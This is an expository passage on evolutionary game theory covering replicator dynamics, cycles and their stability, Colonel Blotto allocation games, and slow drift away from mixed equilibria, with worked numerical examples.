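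With an even number of strategies, an equilibrium that uses them all requires the payoffs to balance exactly. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, work out the case of four. Write aᵢⱼ for the payoff to i against j. All four strategies persist only if

a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0

and the strategies include a ring in which each beats the next. The equilibria then form a line, and every other interior path is a closed loop.

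Matching pennies is an example if each player takes both roles, with a fixed move for each. The four combinations of moves form a ring in which each beats the next and draws with the one opposite. If a win is worth 1, the expression above is 1 − 1 = 0, and all four persist. If strategy 1 wins 1.1 from strategy 2 instead, the expression is 0.1, and strategies 2 and 4 die out. The product of their shares shrinks at a rate of 0.1x₁, so from near-equal shares it halves in about 28 units of time, or a little over two turns of the cycle. An observer who watched only one turn could easily mistake this for a permanent cycle.

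### What time averages rescue

Although the population never settles, its average over time does. Averaging each strategy's growth rate over a time T gives

[ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)]/T = (Ax̄)ᵢ − (the time average of x·Ax),

where x̄ is the list of average shares. On a conserved orbit no share approaches zero, so the left-hand side goes to zero as T grows. All strategies must then earn the same against x̄, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

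The equilibrium therefore still gives the long-run average of any quantity proportional to the shares, such as the average bid in the small all-pay auction. It does not give the long-run average of quantities that depend on squares or products of shares, such as how often two bidders tie. At equilibrium they tie one time in three, but if the shares start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, ties occur between 37.0 and 38.5 per cent of the time at every point of the orbit, so the long-run average is also above one in three. Long-run averages also do not always identify a single equilibrium. In Yin and colleagues' four-strategy contests, different orbits can average to different points on the line of equilibria.

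A cycling population is also never at its average state. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, point out that averaging over time is easy in a computer simulation, but long records of real populations are expensive. Averaging across many populations at one moment is a substitute only if they happen to be spread along their cycles in the right way. The dynamics do not spread them that way, because each population stays on its own orbit.

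### Contests as coupled oscillators

The same work by Lechon-Alonso and colleagues rewrites zero-sum contests in a form familiar from physics. Its building block is the *disc game*, in which each strategy is a point in the plane and a player at (p, q) earns

pq′ − qp′

against a player at (p′, q′). The payoff is twice the area of the triangle that the two points form with the origin, with a plus sign for the player on the clockwise side. It is zero when both points lie on one line through the origin. Rock, Paper and Scissors become three points 120 degrees apart, at a distance of 1.07 from the origin.

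Any symmetric zero-sum contest with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games. The number of disc games is half the rank of the payoff table (the number of independent rows). One is enough for rock-paper-scissors and for every four-strategy contest in which all the strategies persist, while the five-move game needs two.

To see the oscillator, let (P, Q) be the population's average position in a single disc game. A strategy at (p, q) grows at the rate pQ − qP. Let m be the running total of Q over time and n the running total of −P. The strategy's share is then its initial share times e^(pm + qn), so two numbers determine every share, however many strategies there are. Now let E(m, n) be the sum of all these shares. Differentiating it gives

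m′ = ∂E/∂n and n′ = −∂E/∂m.

These are Hamilton's equations, which describe a frictionless pendulum when m is its position, n its momentum and E its energy. E is constant here because the shares always add up to one.

If the origin lies inside the polygon formed by the strategies, the states of equal energy form a closed curve and the population oscillates forever. If it lies outside, m and n go to infinity and strategies die out. Yin and colleagues find only closed loops with four strategies because the motion is that of one oscillator, even though the state space has three dimensions. With two disc games, each share depends on both pairs of running totals, which couples the oscillators. The two periods in the five-move game come from this coupled pair.

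The method is exact when the payoff table has low rank. For larger tables, keeping only the disc games with the greatest weight gives an approximation with far fewer equations than strategies.

### Limit cycles

On a conserved orbit, the size of the swings depends on where the population started, whereas a stable limit cycle has a fixed size. Populations that start inside the cycle swing more widely over time, those that start outside it swing less widely, and all end up on the same loop.

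In one population with three strategies and payoffs from pairwise meetings, this cannot happen. A closed path in the triangle encloses a region that the dynamics carry onto itself, so the region's area must stay the same. In rock-paper-scissors, however, area in the logarithmic coordinates changes at the rate

−(a − b)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁),

which has the same sign everywhere unless a = b. If a and b differ, there can be no closed path. If they are equal, every path is closed and no loop is isolated. For other three-strategy games the rate may change sign, but weighting each patch by suitable powers of the shares restores the argument. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits Christopher Zeeman with the general result in 1980.

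Adding mutation removes this restriction. Suppose players switch from each strategy to each of the others at rate μ, which lowers the real part of the eigenvalues by 3μ. With a = 1 and b = 2, the centre still repels paths if μ is below 1/18, while mutation pushes them away from the boundary, so they keep circling in between. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) describes the resulting stable limit cycle, which appears when the mixture loses its stability. Payoffs that are nonlinear in the shares can also produce one, as in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023).

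With four strategies, the state space has three dimensions and a loop no longer encloses a region that traps paths. The population can be drawn towards a surface in one direction while it spirals outwards along that surface. Chakraborty and colleagues found a stable limit cycle by trial and error in a game with these payoffs:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
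| **Strategy 1** | −0.022 | −0.829 | −0.505 | 5.5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 0.45 | −0.211 | 1.325 | −1.531 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1.295 | −0.008 | −0.326 | −0.96 |
| **Strategy 4** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

No strategy is an equilibrium on its own. The mixed equilibrium contains strategies 1 to 4 in shares of about 26, 41, 22 and 11 per cent. It fails the ESS test because d·Ad is positive when d moves one percentage point each from strategies 2 and 3 to strategy 4. Its eigenvalues are −0.34 and 0.011 ± 0.379i. Disturbances shrink towards a surface because of the negative eigenvalue, and on that surface they spiral outwards, growing by about a fifth in each turn of 16.6 time units. Further from the equilibrium the growth stops, and the population settles into the cycle.

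Chakraborty and colleagues' condition for an oscillatory ESS compares the cycle with a nearby path. Let x̂(t) be the cycle, x(t) the other path, and x̄(t) the average of that other path over the preceding period. The cycle passes if, on average over a period,

x̂(t)·Ax̄(t) is greater than x(t)·Ax̄(t).

In other words, the cycling population does better against the rival's average behaviour than the rival does. When the cycle shrinks to a point, this becomes the ordinary ESS condition. If an oscillatory ESS uses every strategy, there can be no ordinary ESS, so finding a pure ESS rules out such a cycle. In numerical calculations, the cycle in the table meets the condition for an oscillatory ESS. A limit cycle keeps every share away from zero, so its time average is again the mixed equilibrium, even though that equilibrium repels the population.

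### Heteroclinic cycles

*Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) defines a heteroclinic cycle as a set of rest points and the paths that connect them. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycle is the boundary of the triangle, and a population close to it lingers near each corner.

Whether the edge attracts the population depends on two rates at each corner: how fast the population approaches the corner (contraction) and how fast the next strategy draws the population away (expansion). Each full cycle multiplies the length of a stay by the product of the contraction rates divided by the product of the expansion rates. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) states that the cycle attracts the population if the product of the contraction rates is larger. With a = 1 and b = 2, the stay doubles at each of the three corners,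 so the ratio is 8.

Time averages do not converge because these stays keep growing. The latest stay takes up half of the elapsed time, and the one before it a quarter. When Paper's stay ends, the averages are about 57 per cent Paper, 29 per cent Rock and 14 per cent Scissors. When Scissors' stay ends, its average is 57 per cent. The argument that averages converge on a conserved orbit fails here because the shares now fall exponentially, so ln xᵢ(T)/T does not go to zero.

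### Reading cycles off the payoffs

A *preference graph* shows where such cycles may occur without solving the replicator equation. Each node is a combination of pure strategies, one for each player. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player gains by making that switch. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of nodes that can all be reached from each other and that no arrow leaves. Hawk-Dove between two populations has two sink equilibria, each with one side all Hawk and the other all Dove. In matching pennies, all four nodes form a single sink equilibrium.

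Because computers can find sink equilibria quickly, theorists hoped that they would match the replicator equation's attractors one to one. Earlier work had established that every attractor contains at least one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disprove the conjecture. One of their examples contains a part in which three players choose between two strategies. If the share w of the second strategy is the same for all three, the equation is

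w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative. One path leads from w = 0 to the mixture at 0.5 and another from there to w = 1, so an attractor that contains w = 0 must also contain w = 1. Yet no series of profitable switches by single players leads from w = 0 to w = 1. The connection runs through a mixture, so the graph does not show it.

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a condition under which the match is exact. In every two-by-two part of the game where three of the four nodes belong to the sink equilibrium, the gain from switching into the node diagonally opposite the excluded one must be at least as large as the gain from switching out of it. Zero-sum contests always meet this condition, and so do cycles in which every switch gains the same amount.

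A game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 has a cycle of this kind. Two players each name a number from 1 to 3. The first wins a prize of 1 by naming the same number as the second. The second wins it by naming the next number up, with 1 following 3. Otherwise nobody wins. The only equilibrium is a third each, but the profitable switches lead round six nodes:

(1, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 1) → (1, 1).

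The winning strategy changes with every step. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares changes by the difference between their accumulated payoffs, so a strategy takes over when its accumulated payoff catches up.

Take the stay at (1, 2), which ends when the first population moves from 1 to 2. Number 2 has to recover what it lost in the stay at (1, 1), just before, and in the stay at (3, 3), three stays back. It gains one unit of payoff per unit of time, so each stay is as long as the previous one plus the one three stays back. If three stays last 1 unit each, the next ones last

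2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 19, 28, 41, 60, …

Each stay is longer than the one before by a factor that approaches 1.466, and each lap lasts about 9.9 times as long as the previous one. The fraction of time a player has spent on any one number keeps moving between 13 and 59 per cent. Before the stay of 60 units, the strategy that takes over at its end has a share of about 10⁻²⁶, far less than one player in any real population.

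Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, turn this calculation into a general test. For each arrow in a proposed cycle, they write a matrix that updates the accumulated payoffs during one stay. Multiplying the matrices gives the effect of one lap. The cycle is stable if the product has a real eigenvalue greater than 1 that exceeds all the others in absolute value, and if its eigenvector corresponds to stays of positive length in the right order. In Shapley's game, that eigenvalue is the factor of 9.9.

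They prove that a cycle is stable under the replicator equation exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, so the prediction is the same whichever of the two rules players follow. Any cycle of more than four nodes that forms a sink equilibrium passes the test. Despite the paper's title, these cycles are heteroclinic under the replicator equation, and the population never completes two laps in the same time. The test can check a given cycle, but how hard it is to find one in a large game remains an open question.

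Cycles of four nodes are an exception. In matching pennies, the effects of the stays at the four nodes cancel over a lap, so the next lap takes exactly as long. This happens even when the payoffs are unequal, because any two-by-two game whose arrows form a ring is equivalent to a zero-sum game for this purpose. The loops therefore persist when payoffs change slightly.

### Telling the cycles apart

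Most conserved orbits are less robust than those of matching pennies. If losses in rock-paper-scissors rise from 1 to 1.01, the closed loops become outward spirals, and a small deviation doubles in about 38 turns. A short record could not distinguish this from a conserved orbit. The most informative experiment is to disturb the population and see whether the size of its swings returns to its old value. In a single population with payoffs from pairwise meetings, the three kinds differ as follows:

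| | Conserved orbit | Stable limit cycle | Attracting heteroclinic cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewest strategies** | three | four, or three with mutation | three |
| **Size of the swings** | depends on the start | the same from all nearby starts | grows until one strategy at a time has almost everyone |
| **Length of a turn** | constant with three or four strategies; may vary with more | settles to a fixed value | grows by a constant factor |
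| **After a small disturbance** | moves to a neighbouring orbit | returns to the old cycle | returns to the boundary, with the timing shifted |
| **Time average** | an equilibrium | the mixed equilibrium | never converges |
| **After a small change in payoffs** | usually spirals in or out, or loses strategies | persists with a slightly different size and period | persists as long as contraction outweighs expansion |

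## Contests fought on several fronts

In the contests described so far, a strategy was usually a single choice, such as a bid or a waiting time. Armies, political parties and advertisers also have to divide limited resources among several places. The standard model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides each secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several fronts, and the side with more troops on a front takes it. Each side wants to take as many fronts as possible or, in some versions, more than the other side. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who described it in 1921. Its uses now include election campaigns and the defence of computer networks.

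The number of strategies in a Blotto game grows very quickly with the number of troops and fronts. There are 28 ways to divide 6 troops among 3 fronts and 234,531,275 ways to divide 120 troops among 6 fronts. Modellers who apply the replicator equation to the game often keep only a few strategies, and which ones they keep can determine the result.

### Why a fixed allocation can be beaten

Suppose both sides have the same number of troops and fight over three fronts, and taking two fronts wins. A side that knows its opponent's allocation can abandon the opponent's strongest front and send one troop more than the opponent to each of the other two. It has enough troops to do this whenever the strongest front holds at least two. That is always the case when each side has four or more troops, so every fixed allocation then loses to some other and the game has no pure equilibrium. With three troops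 each, no allocation beats (1, 1, 1).

Small changes in the rules can change this result. According to *Colonel Blotto Game* (2024), Borel found a pure solution for any force of fewer than 7 troops. That agrees with the argument above if every front must receive at least one troop, because no other division of six troops then beats (2, 2, 2). If a side may leave a front empty, (3, 3, 0) beats it.

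Dividing the troops more finely doesn't restore a pure equilibrium. In *Two notes on the blotto game*, Weinstein considers two sides that each divide one unit of resources among three fronts. A mixed strategy is an equilibrium strategy if the amount sent to each front is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2/3. In *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, Hart (2008) finds optimal strategies for indivisible troops whenever the two sides are equally strong.

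### Six troops on three fronts

Suppose each side has six troops, and a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. We start with three allocations. (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2) on the first two fronts, (4, 1, 1) beats (3, 3, 0) on the first and third, and (2, 2, 2) beats (4, 1, 1) on the second and third. This is rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, so under the replicator equation the shares of the three allocations move in closed loops around the point where they are equal.

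Now add (0, 3, 3), which is (3, 3, 0) with the fronts in a different order. The payoffs to the allocation in the left-hand column are:

| | against (2, 2, 2) | against (3, 3, 0) | against (4, 1, 1) | against (0, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(2, 2, 2)** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **(3, 3, 0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **(4, 1, 1)** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **(0, 3, 3)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Against equal shares of the first three allocations, (0, 3, 3) earns (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, while those three earn nothing. A very small group of players using (0, 3, 3) grows about a hundredfold in 7 units of time, which is less than the first three would take to complete one small loop. This allocation also invades a population that is already cycling, because the three shares average one third each over a loop. The ring was neutrally stable only because the model left out other allocations.

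The invader never loses to any of these allocations, so its share never falls. Eventually only (0, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 0) remain. But (1, 4, 1) beats both, so if a few players try it, the population changes again.

The model has to include all 28 allocations to show where this ends. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) gives an equilibrium in which each front receives 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops with equal probability. The equilibrium uses (2, 2, 2) and each ordering of (3, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 1) with probability 1/10, and each ordering of (4, 2, 0) with probability 1/20. Against this mixture, a front with s troops, where s is at most 4, has an s/5 chance of winning and a (4 − s)/5 chance of losing. The differences between these two chances add up to zero over the three fronts, so all 19 allocations with at most 4 troops on any front break even on average.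 The other nine waste troops on a front that they would have won anyway. The orderings of (5, 1, 0) lose 0.2 on average, and those of (6, 0, 0) lose 0.6.

Other mixtures with the same probabilities on each front are also equilibria, and some of them use all 19 allocations. The relative entropy between such an equilibrium and the population falls at a rate of 0.2 times the share of players using orderings of (5, 1, 0), plus 0.6 times the share using orderings of (6, 0, 0). When all the allocations are present, those nine therefore die out. The other 19 keep circulating without settling into a final mixture, as in any zero-sum contest with an equilibrium that uses every strategy.

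### Allocations that people played

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, applied the replicator equation to allocations that people had used in a Blotto game on Facebook. Each player divided 100 troops among five fronts, which allows about 4.6 million allocations. Tuyls and colleagues examined three allocations at a time and assumed that players assign the five numbers in an allocation to the fronts in random order.

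Three of the strongest allocations gave a simple result, in which (37, 37, 21, 3, 2) displaced the other two. Three of the most common ones formed a ring:

- (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) always beats (10, 10, 35, 35, 10);
- (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) beats (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) nine times in ten;
- (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) always beats (20, 20, 20, 20, 20).

Under the replicator equation, the population shares of these three allocations cycle around a mixture of about 29 per cent for the even split, 36 per cent for the 35-troop allocation and 36 per cent for the 33-troop allocation. Of the Facebook players who used one of the three, 60 per cent chose the even split.

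Tuyls and colleagues argue that such three-strategy plots still give useful information about the full game. The plots show which allocations can form a cycle, but not that the cycle would last. The most common allocation on Facebook, (34, 33, 33, 0, 0), would invade the ring's mixed equilibrium because it scores 53.6 per cent against it, counting draws as half a win.

### Linking the fronts

*General Blotto* (Golman and Page, 2009) extends the game to more general payoffs and to externalities between fronts, so that the value of troops on one front can depend on what happens on others. Most of these games still have no pure equilibrium. But when Golman and Page modelled learning with the replicator equation, they found that the extended games can have more predictable dynamics than the original. They call this a paradox because adding realistic structure can make the game less complex.

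A small extension of the six-troop game shows how this can happen. Suppose a supply line connects each pair of fronts, and holding it requires troops at both ends. A player takes the line if the product of its troops on the two fronts is larger than the opponent's. Each front is worth 1 and each line is worth w, and a player's payoff is the value of what it takes minus what it loses. When w = 0, this is the original contest.

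Against (2, 2, 2), the allocation (3, 3, 0) still takes two of the three fronts, but it takes only one supply line because its empty front cuts the other two. It therefore wins by 1 − w. In the original game, every allocation was beatable because a side lost little by abandoning one front. The supply lines increase that loss.

| Value of a line | Allocations that survive under the replicator equation | Long-run behaviour |
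|---|---|---|
| 0 | the 19 with at most 4 troops on any front | endless cycling |
| 0.5 | 10: (2, 2, 2) and the orderings of (3, 3, 0) and (3, 2, 1) | endless cycling |
| above 1 | (2, 2, 2) only | everyone uses it |

With w = 0.5, there is still no pure equilibrium, but nine more allocations die out, so an observer can rule out more states. When w is above 1, (2, 2, 2) beats every other allocation, and its share rises until everyone uses it, provided at least a few players start with it.

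Making the result on each front less certain can have the same effect. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) compares the rule that the larger force always wins with a lottery, in which a side's chance of taking a front equals its share of the troops there. The first rule generally leads to mixed equilibria, while the lottery usually allows pure ones. In the six-troop game with a lottery on each front, (2, 2, 2) takes an average of 1.8 fronts against (3, 3, 0) and more than 1.5 against any other allocation. If players want to take as many fronts as possible, the replicator equation again leads everyone to (2, 2, 2).

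### Ties and the Arad-Rubinstein game

In 2012, Arad and Rubinstein published an experiment in which each player divided 120 troops among six fronts. A tied front counted as lost for both sides, so the game was not zero-sum. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski constructed an equilibrium for it by grouping the fronts into three pairs. A player draws a number j between 0 and 40 at random and sends j troops to one front in each pair and 40 − j to the other. Each front then receives every number from 0 to 40 with probability 1/41, and each player wins 120/41, or about 2.93, fronts on average. Sending more than 40 troops to a front doesn't help, because the 41st troop can at best turn a tie into a win, which happens one time in 41, and taking it from another front reduces the chance of winning there by at least as much.

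This is one of very many equilibria. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each front appears in some equilibrium. Allocations that use only one or two fronts appear in no equilibrium. Eliminating weakly dominated strategies is a common way to narrow down equilibria, but it does not help here because no allocation weakly dominates another.

The replicator equation gives a more definite answer, which depends on the tie rule. Let τ be the payoff to each side from a tied front, so that τ is 1/2 when they split its value and 0 in the Arad-Rubinstein game. The two players' payoffs add up to the number of fronts plus (2τ − 1) times the number of ties. The constant part drops out of the stability test, leaving

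d·Ad = (τ − ½) Σₖ Σᵥ dₖ(v)²,

where dₖ(v) is the change in the share of players who send v troops to front k.

If a tied front is worth less than half to each side (τ < 1/2), every disturbance that changes how many troops the fronts receive shrinks. For example, a surplus of players who send 20 troops to a front makes ties at 20 more common, which lowers the payoff from sending 20. In the Arad-Rubinstein game, a single population that starts with every allocation present therefore approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 40 on each front. When τ is above 1/2, the uniform distribution is still an equilibrium, even if τ exceeds 1, but disturbances grow. In the ring of (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 1), with players counting fronts, the real part of the eigenvalues is τ − 1/2.

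The pull acts only on the distribution on each front, which many different sets of allocations can produce. Once the population reaches that distribution, all the allocations in use earn the same payoff, so the final share of (20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20), for example, depends on where the population started.

With two separate populations, ties that are worth nothing have the opposite effect. Each side gains by avoiding the numbers that the other uses, so differences between the sides grow. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski describe equilibria in which one side sends only odd numbers of troops to each front and the other sends only even numbers, so they never tie. Each side then wins three fronts on average instead of 2.93.

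The grid matters because it determines how often ties occur. At equilibrium, the two sides tie on a given front one time in five in the six-troop game and one time in 41 in the Arad-Rubinstein game. Spreading the same overall deviation over 41 troop levels instead of 5 also makes the sum of squares about eight times smaller, which weakens the pull. If troops are perfectly divisible, the tie rule often makes no difference.

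### What adaptive learning selects

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also simulated fictitious play, in which players best-respond to past moves. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), this rule converges in zero-sum games generally, including matching pennies. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski treated all orderings of an allocation as one strategy to make the computation manageable, which left 436,140 strategies. After 50 million rounds, the learned mixture used 11,008 of them.

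The table compares their ranks in that mixture with Arad and Rubinstein's ranking of what people chose. Arad and Rubinstein counted different orderings of the same allocation separately, so some allocations have several ranks.

| Allocation | Rank in the experiment | Rank in the learned mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 troops on every front | 1 | 1 |
| 30 on each of four fronts | 2, 3 and 7 | 19 |
| all 120 on one front | 4 | not used |
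| 21 on each of five fronts, 15 on the sixth | 5 | 30 |
| 24 on each of five fronts | 6 and 9 | 8 |
| 40 on each of three fronts | 8 | 12 |

The even split came first in both. The allocation that did best in the experiment, (31, 31, 31, 23, 2, 2), ranked only 272nd in the learned mixture. An allocation can do well against a particular group of people without being common after long learning.

The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people learned this way. They may have chosen round numbers and even splits because these are easy to think of. Payoffs also don't determine the shares of individual allocations at equilibrium, so another learning rule or starting point could produce a different ranking with the same distribution on each front.

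With more than two players, the tie rule also affects how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, study players who value the fronts differently. If everyone tied for the largest force on a front receives the front's full value, an algorithm can find a pure equilibrium quickly. If they split the value, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players, which means it is at least as hard as finding equilibria in general two-player games, for which no fast method is known. We should therefore not expect players who learn by trial and error to find an equilibrium quickly in every case.

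### Unequal forces

When one side is weaker, spreading its troops evenly can leave it outnumbered on every front. With three troops against (2, 2, 2), the allocation (1, 1, 1) wins no fronts, while (3, 0, 0) wins one. The stronger side can counter (3, 0, 0) with (4, 1, 1), so the weaker side also has to make its choice of front unpredictable.

Vié (2021), in *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, found this kind of concentration in simulations. A genetic algorithm starts with random strategies, combines the most successful ones and makes small random changes. Unlike the replicator equation, it can discover allocations that nobody used at the start. Vié's version reached the known equilibrium when the sides were equally strong. When they were not, the weaker side learned to concentrate on the most valuable fronts, a pattern that Vié calls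 "guerilla warfare" and that also appears in experiments. Vié had no exact solution for unequal forces to compare with this result, so the simulations do not prove that the pattern is an equilibrium.

The weaker side can also choose a front where money or numbers count for less. In *Contests in two fronts*, de Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues model this with two simultaneous Tullock contests. On one front, such as conventional war, the exponent is above 1, so the richer side's chance of winning is higher than its share of the spending. On the other, such as guerrilla war, the exponent is below 1, and the poorer side's chance is higher than its share. A side that wins both fronts takes all the resources, and if each side wins one, both keep what they had.

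De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues study best replies rather than the replicator equation. They find that no pure equilibrium exists when the ratio of the weaker side's resources to the stronger side's is below a critical value. The best-reply conditions imply that at any pure equilibrium, both sides divide their resources between the two fronts in the same proportions. With exponents of 5 and 0.5, such an equilibrium exists only if the weaker side has at least about 78 per cent of the stronger side's resources.

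If the weaker side has half the stronger side's resources, it abandons the costly front once its rival commits more than about 58.5 per cent there. The stronger side then needs only a token force on that front and moves the rest to the cheap one. That gives the weaker side reason to return to the costly front, both sides raise their spending there, and the best replies cycle.

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues interpret the region with an equilibrium as war and the region without one as peace. In their model, a side wants to fight if it expects to end up with more than it has. By that standard, a side may want to fight even when there is no equilibrium. In the example just given, the stronger side starts with 1 and can guarantee an expected 1.23 by committing 58.5 per cent to the costly front, whatever the weaker side does.

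Their conclusion also depends on what happens when each side wins one front. They find that peace occurs between very unequal sides if both keep their resources, but between nearly equal sides if the winner of each front takes everything that both invested in it.

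## Mixtures that last a long time without being stable

A population can stay near a mixed equilibrium for hundreds of cycles even though nothing brings it back after a disturbance. We call such a mixture *quasi-stable*, though the label is not standard and differs slightly in meaning from two established terms. A *metastable* state recovers from small disturbances and is lost only after a rare large one. A *quasi-stationary* distribution describes a population that is certain to lose a strategy eventually, and gives the probability of each state given that no strategy has been lost yet. In a quasi-stable mixture, small disturbances persist or grow very slowly. The population may leave the mixture because the payoffs are slightly out of balance, because strategies change in discrete steps, or because chance shifts the strategies' shares in a finite population.

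### Payoffs slightly out of balance

In rock-paper-scissors with wins of a and losses of b, the real part of the eigenvalues is (b − a)/6. If b is slightly larger than a, a small deviation therefore doubles in a time of

6 ln 2/(b − a), or about 4.16/(b − a).

With a = 1, this gives:

| Loss b | Doubling time | Turns per doubling | Growth per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42 | 4 | 19% |
| 1.01 | 416 | 38 | 1.8% |
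| 1.001 | 4,159 | 382 | 0.18% |

With b = 1.01, a deviation of 1 percentage point takes about 1,380 units of time to grow to 10 points. Because the deviation grows exponentially, starting ten times closer to the equilibrium adds only another 1,380 units.

A population can also leave a mixture slowly without cycling. Suppose two populations play Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, and players meet members of the other population in 51 per cent of their encounters. The gap between the two populations' shares of Hawks then takes 69 units of time to double.

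### Steps that lead outwards

Even when wins and losses balance exactly, the discrete replicator rule moves the population away from the mixture. In a zero-sum contest within one population, the average payoff is zero, so with a background payoff of c the rule becomes

next xᵢ = xᵢ(1 + fᵢ/c).

Suppose that an equilibrium x* uses every strategy, and let H again be the relative entropy between x* and the population. In one step it changes by

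−Σ xᵢ* ln(1 + fᵢ/c).

The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

Σ xᵢ* ln(1 + fᵢ/c) ≤ ln(1 + x*·Ax/c).

The term x*·Ax is what the equilibrium mixture earns against the population. It is zero because, in a zero-sum contest, an equilibrium that mixes all the strategies earns zero against every opponent. The right-hand side is therefore ln 1 = 0, so H cannot fall. H rises at every step unless all the strategies earn the same, in which case the population is already at an equilibrium.

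The following steps use rock-paper-scissors with a = b = 1 and c = 2:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the shares | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0300 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 34.5% | 18.0% | 0.0295 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 43.6% | 39.6% | 16.8% | 0.0290 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 38.6% | 44.9% | 16.5% | 0.0286 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 33.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% | 0.0281 | 0.092 |

Under the continuous equation, the last two columns would not change. They change in discrete time because each step follows the tangent and lands outside the closed loop that the continuous path follows. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) applies this idea to a family of learning rules that includes exponential updating. Under these rules, the distance from a fully mixed equilibrium never decreases, and play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely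 often. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), play still tends to the boundary under a stochastic version of the exponential rule.

Near the centre, each step multiplies a small deviation by √(1 + 1/(3c²)). With c = 2, the deviation grows by 4 per cent a step and more than doubles in one turn around the centre, which takes 22 steps. With c = 20, it grows by 9 per cent a turn. One step covers about 1/c units of time, so the deviation grows at a rate of about 1/(6c). The continuous equation gives the same rate if the loss b is 1 + 1/c instead of 1. A simulation with c = 100 therefore drifts outwards about as fast as the continuous equation with b = 1.01.

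If wins are larger than losses, they can outweigh this drift, but only when the steps are small enough. The mixture attracts the population under the discrete rule if

c > ab/(a − b).

With a = 1.1 and b = 1, c has to exceed 11. With c = 5 the population spirals outwards, although the mixture is an ESS.

The drift also depends on the order in which the populations update. In matching pennies between two populations, with c = 10, simultaneous updates increase a small deviation by 37 per cent a turn. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a rule in which the second population responds to the first one's new shares. This rule preserves volume, as the continuous equation does, and small deviations no longer grow from turn to turn.

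Some contests do proceed in steps. Veller and Rajpaul (2018), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, consider a large knockout tournament in which the winner of each bout takes two places in the next round. They prove that when three types beat one another in a ring, the mixture is always unstable. If a type's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, their rule is the discrete replicator rule with c = 1 for a zero-sum contest, so Jensen's inequality applies to the tournament too.

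The closed loops of the continuous equation may therefore result from the modeller's choice of equation. Akin and Losert's *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games* (1984) concludes that such conservative models are appropriate only when the theory behind them requires something to be conserved.

### Chance in finite populations

In a finite population, chance alone can remove strategies. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (Dobrinevski and Frey, 2010) studies N players of rock-paper-scissors who meet in random pairs. The loser of each meeting adopts the winner's strategy. For large N, the shares follow the replicator equation with a = b = 1, which keeps the product of the three shares constant.

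A short calculation shows what chance does to this product. Let R, P and S be the numbers of players using Rock, Paper and Scissors. When Paper beats Rock, P rises by one and R falls by one, so the product RPS changes by

S[(P + 1)(R − 1) − PR] = S(R − P − 1).

Such meetings occur at a rate of PR/N, so they contribute RPS(R − P − 1)/N to the product's average rate of change. Adding the corresponding terms for the other two pairs gives

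RPS[(R − P − 1) + (P − S − 1) + (S − R − 1)]/N = −3RPS/N.

The differences between the numbers cancel, leaving only the three −1s, so on average the product shrinks at a rate of 3/N. With 1,000 players, it halves in 231 units of time, or about 21 small cycles. A single population may drift inwards for a while, but nothing keeps it there, and the product eventually reaches zero. One strategy has then died out, and of the remaining two, the one that beats the other takes over.

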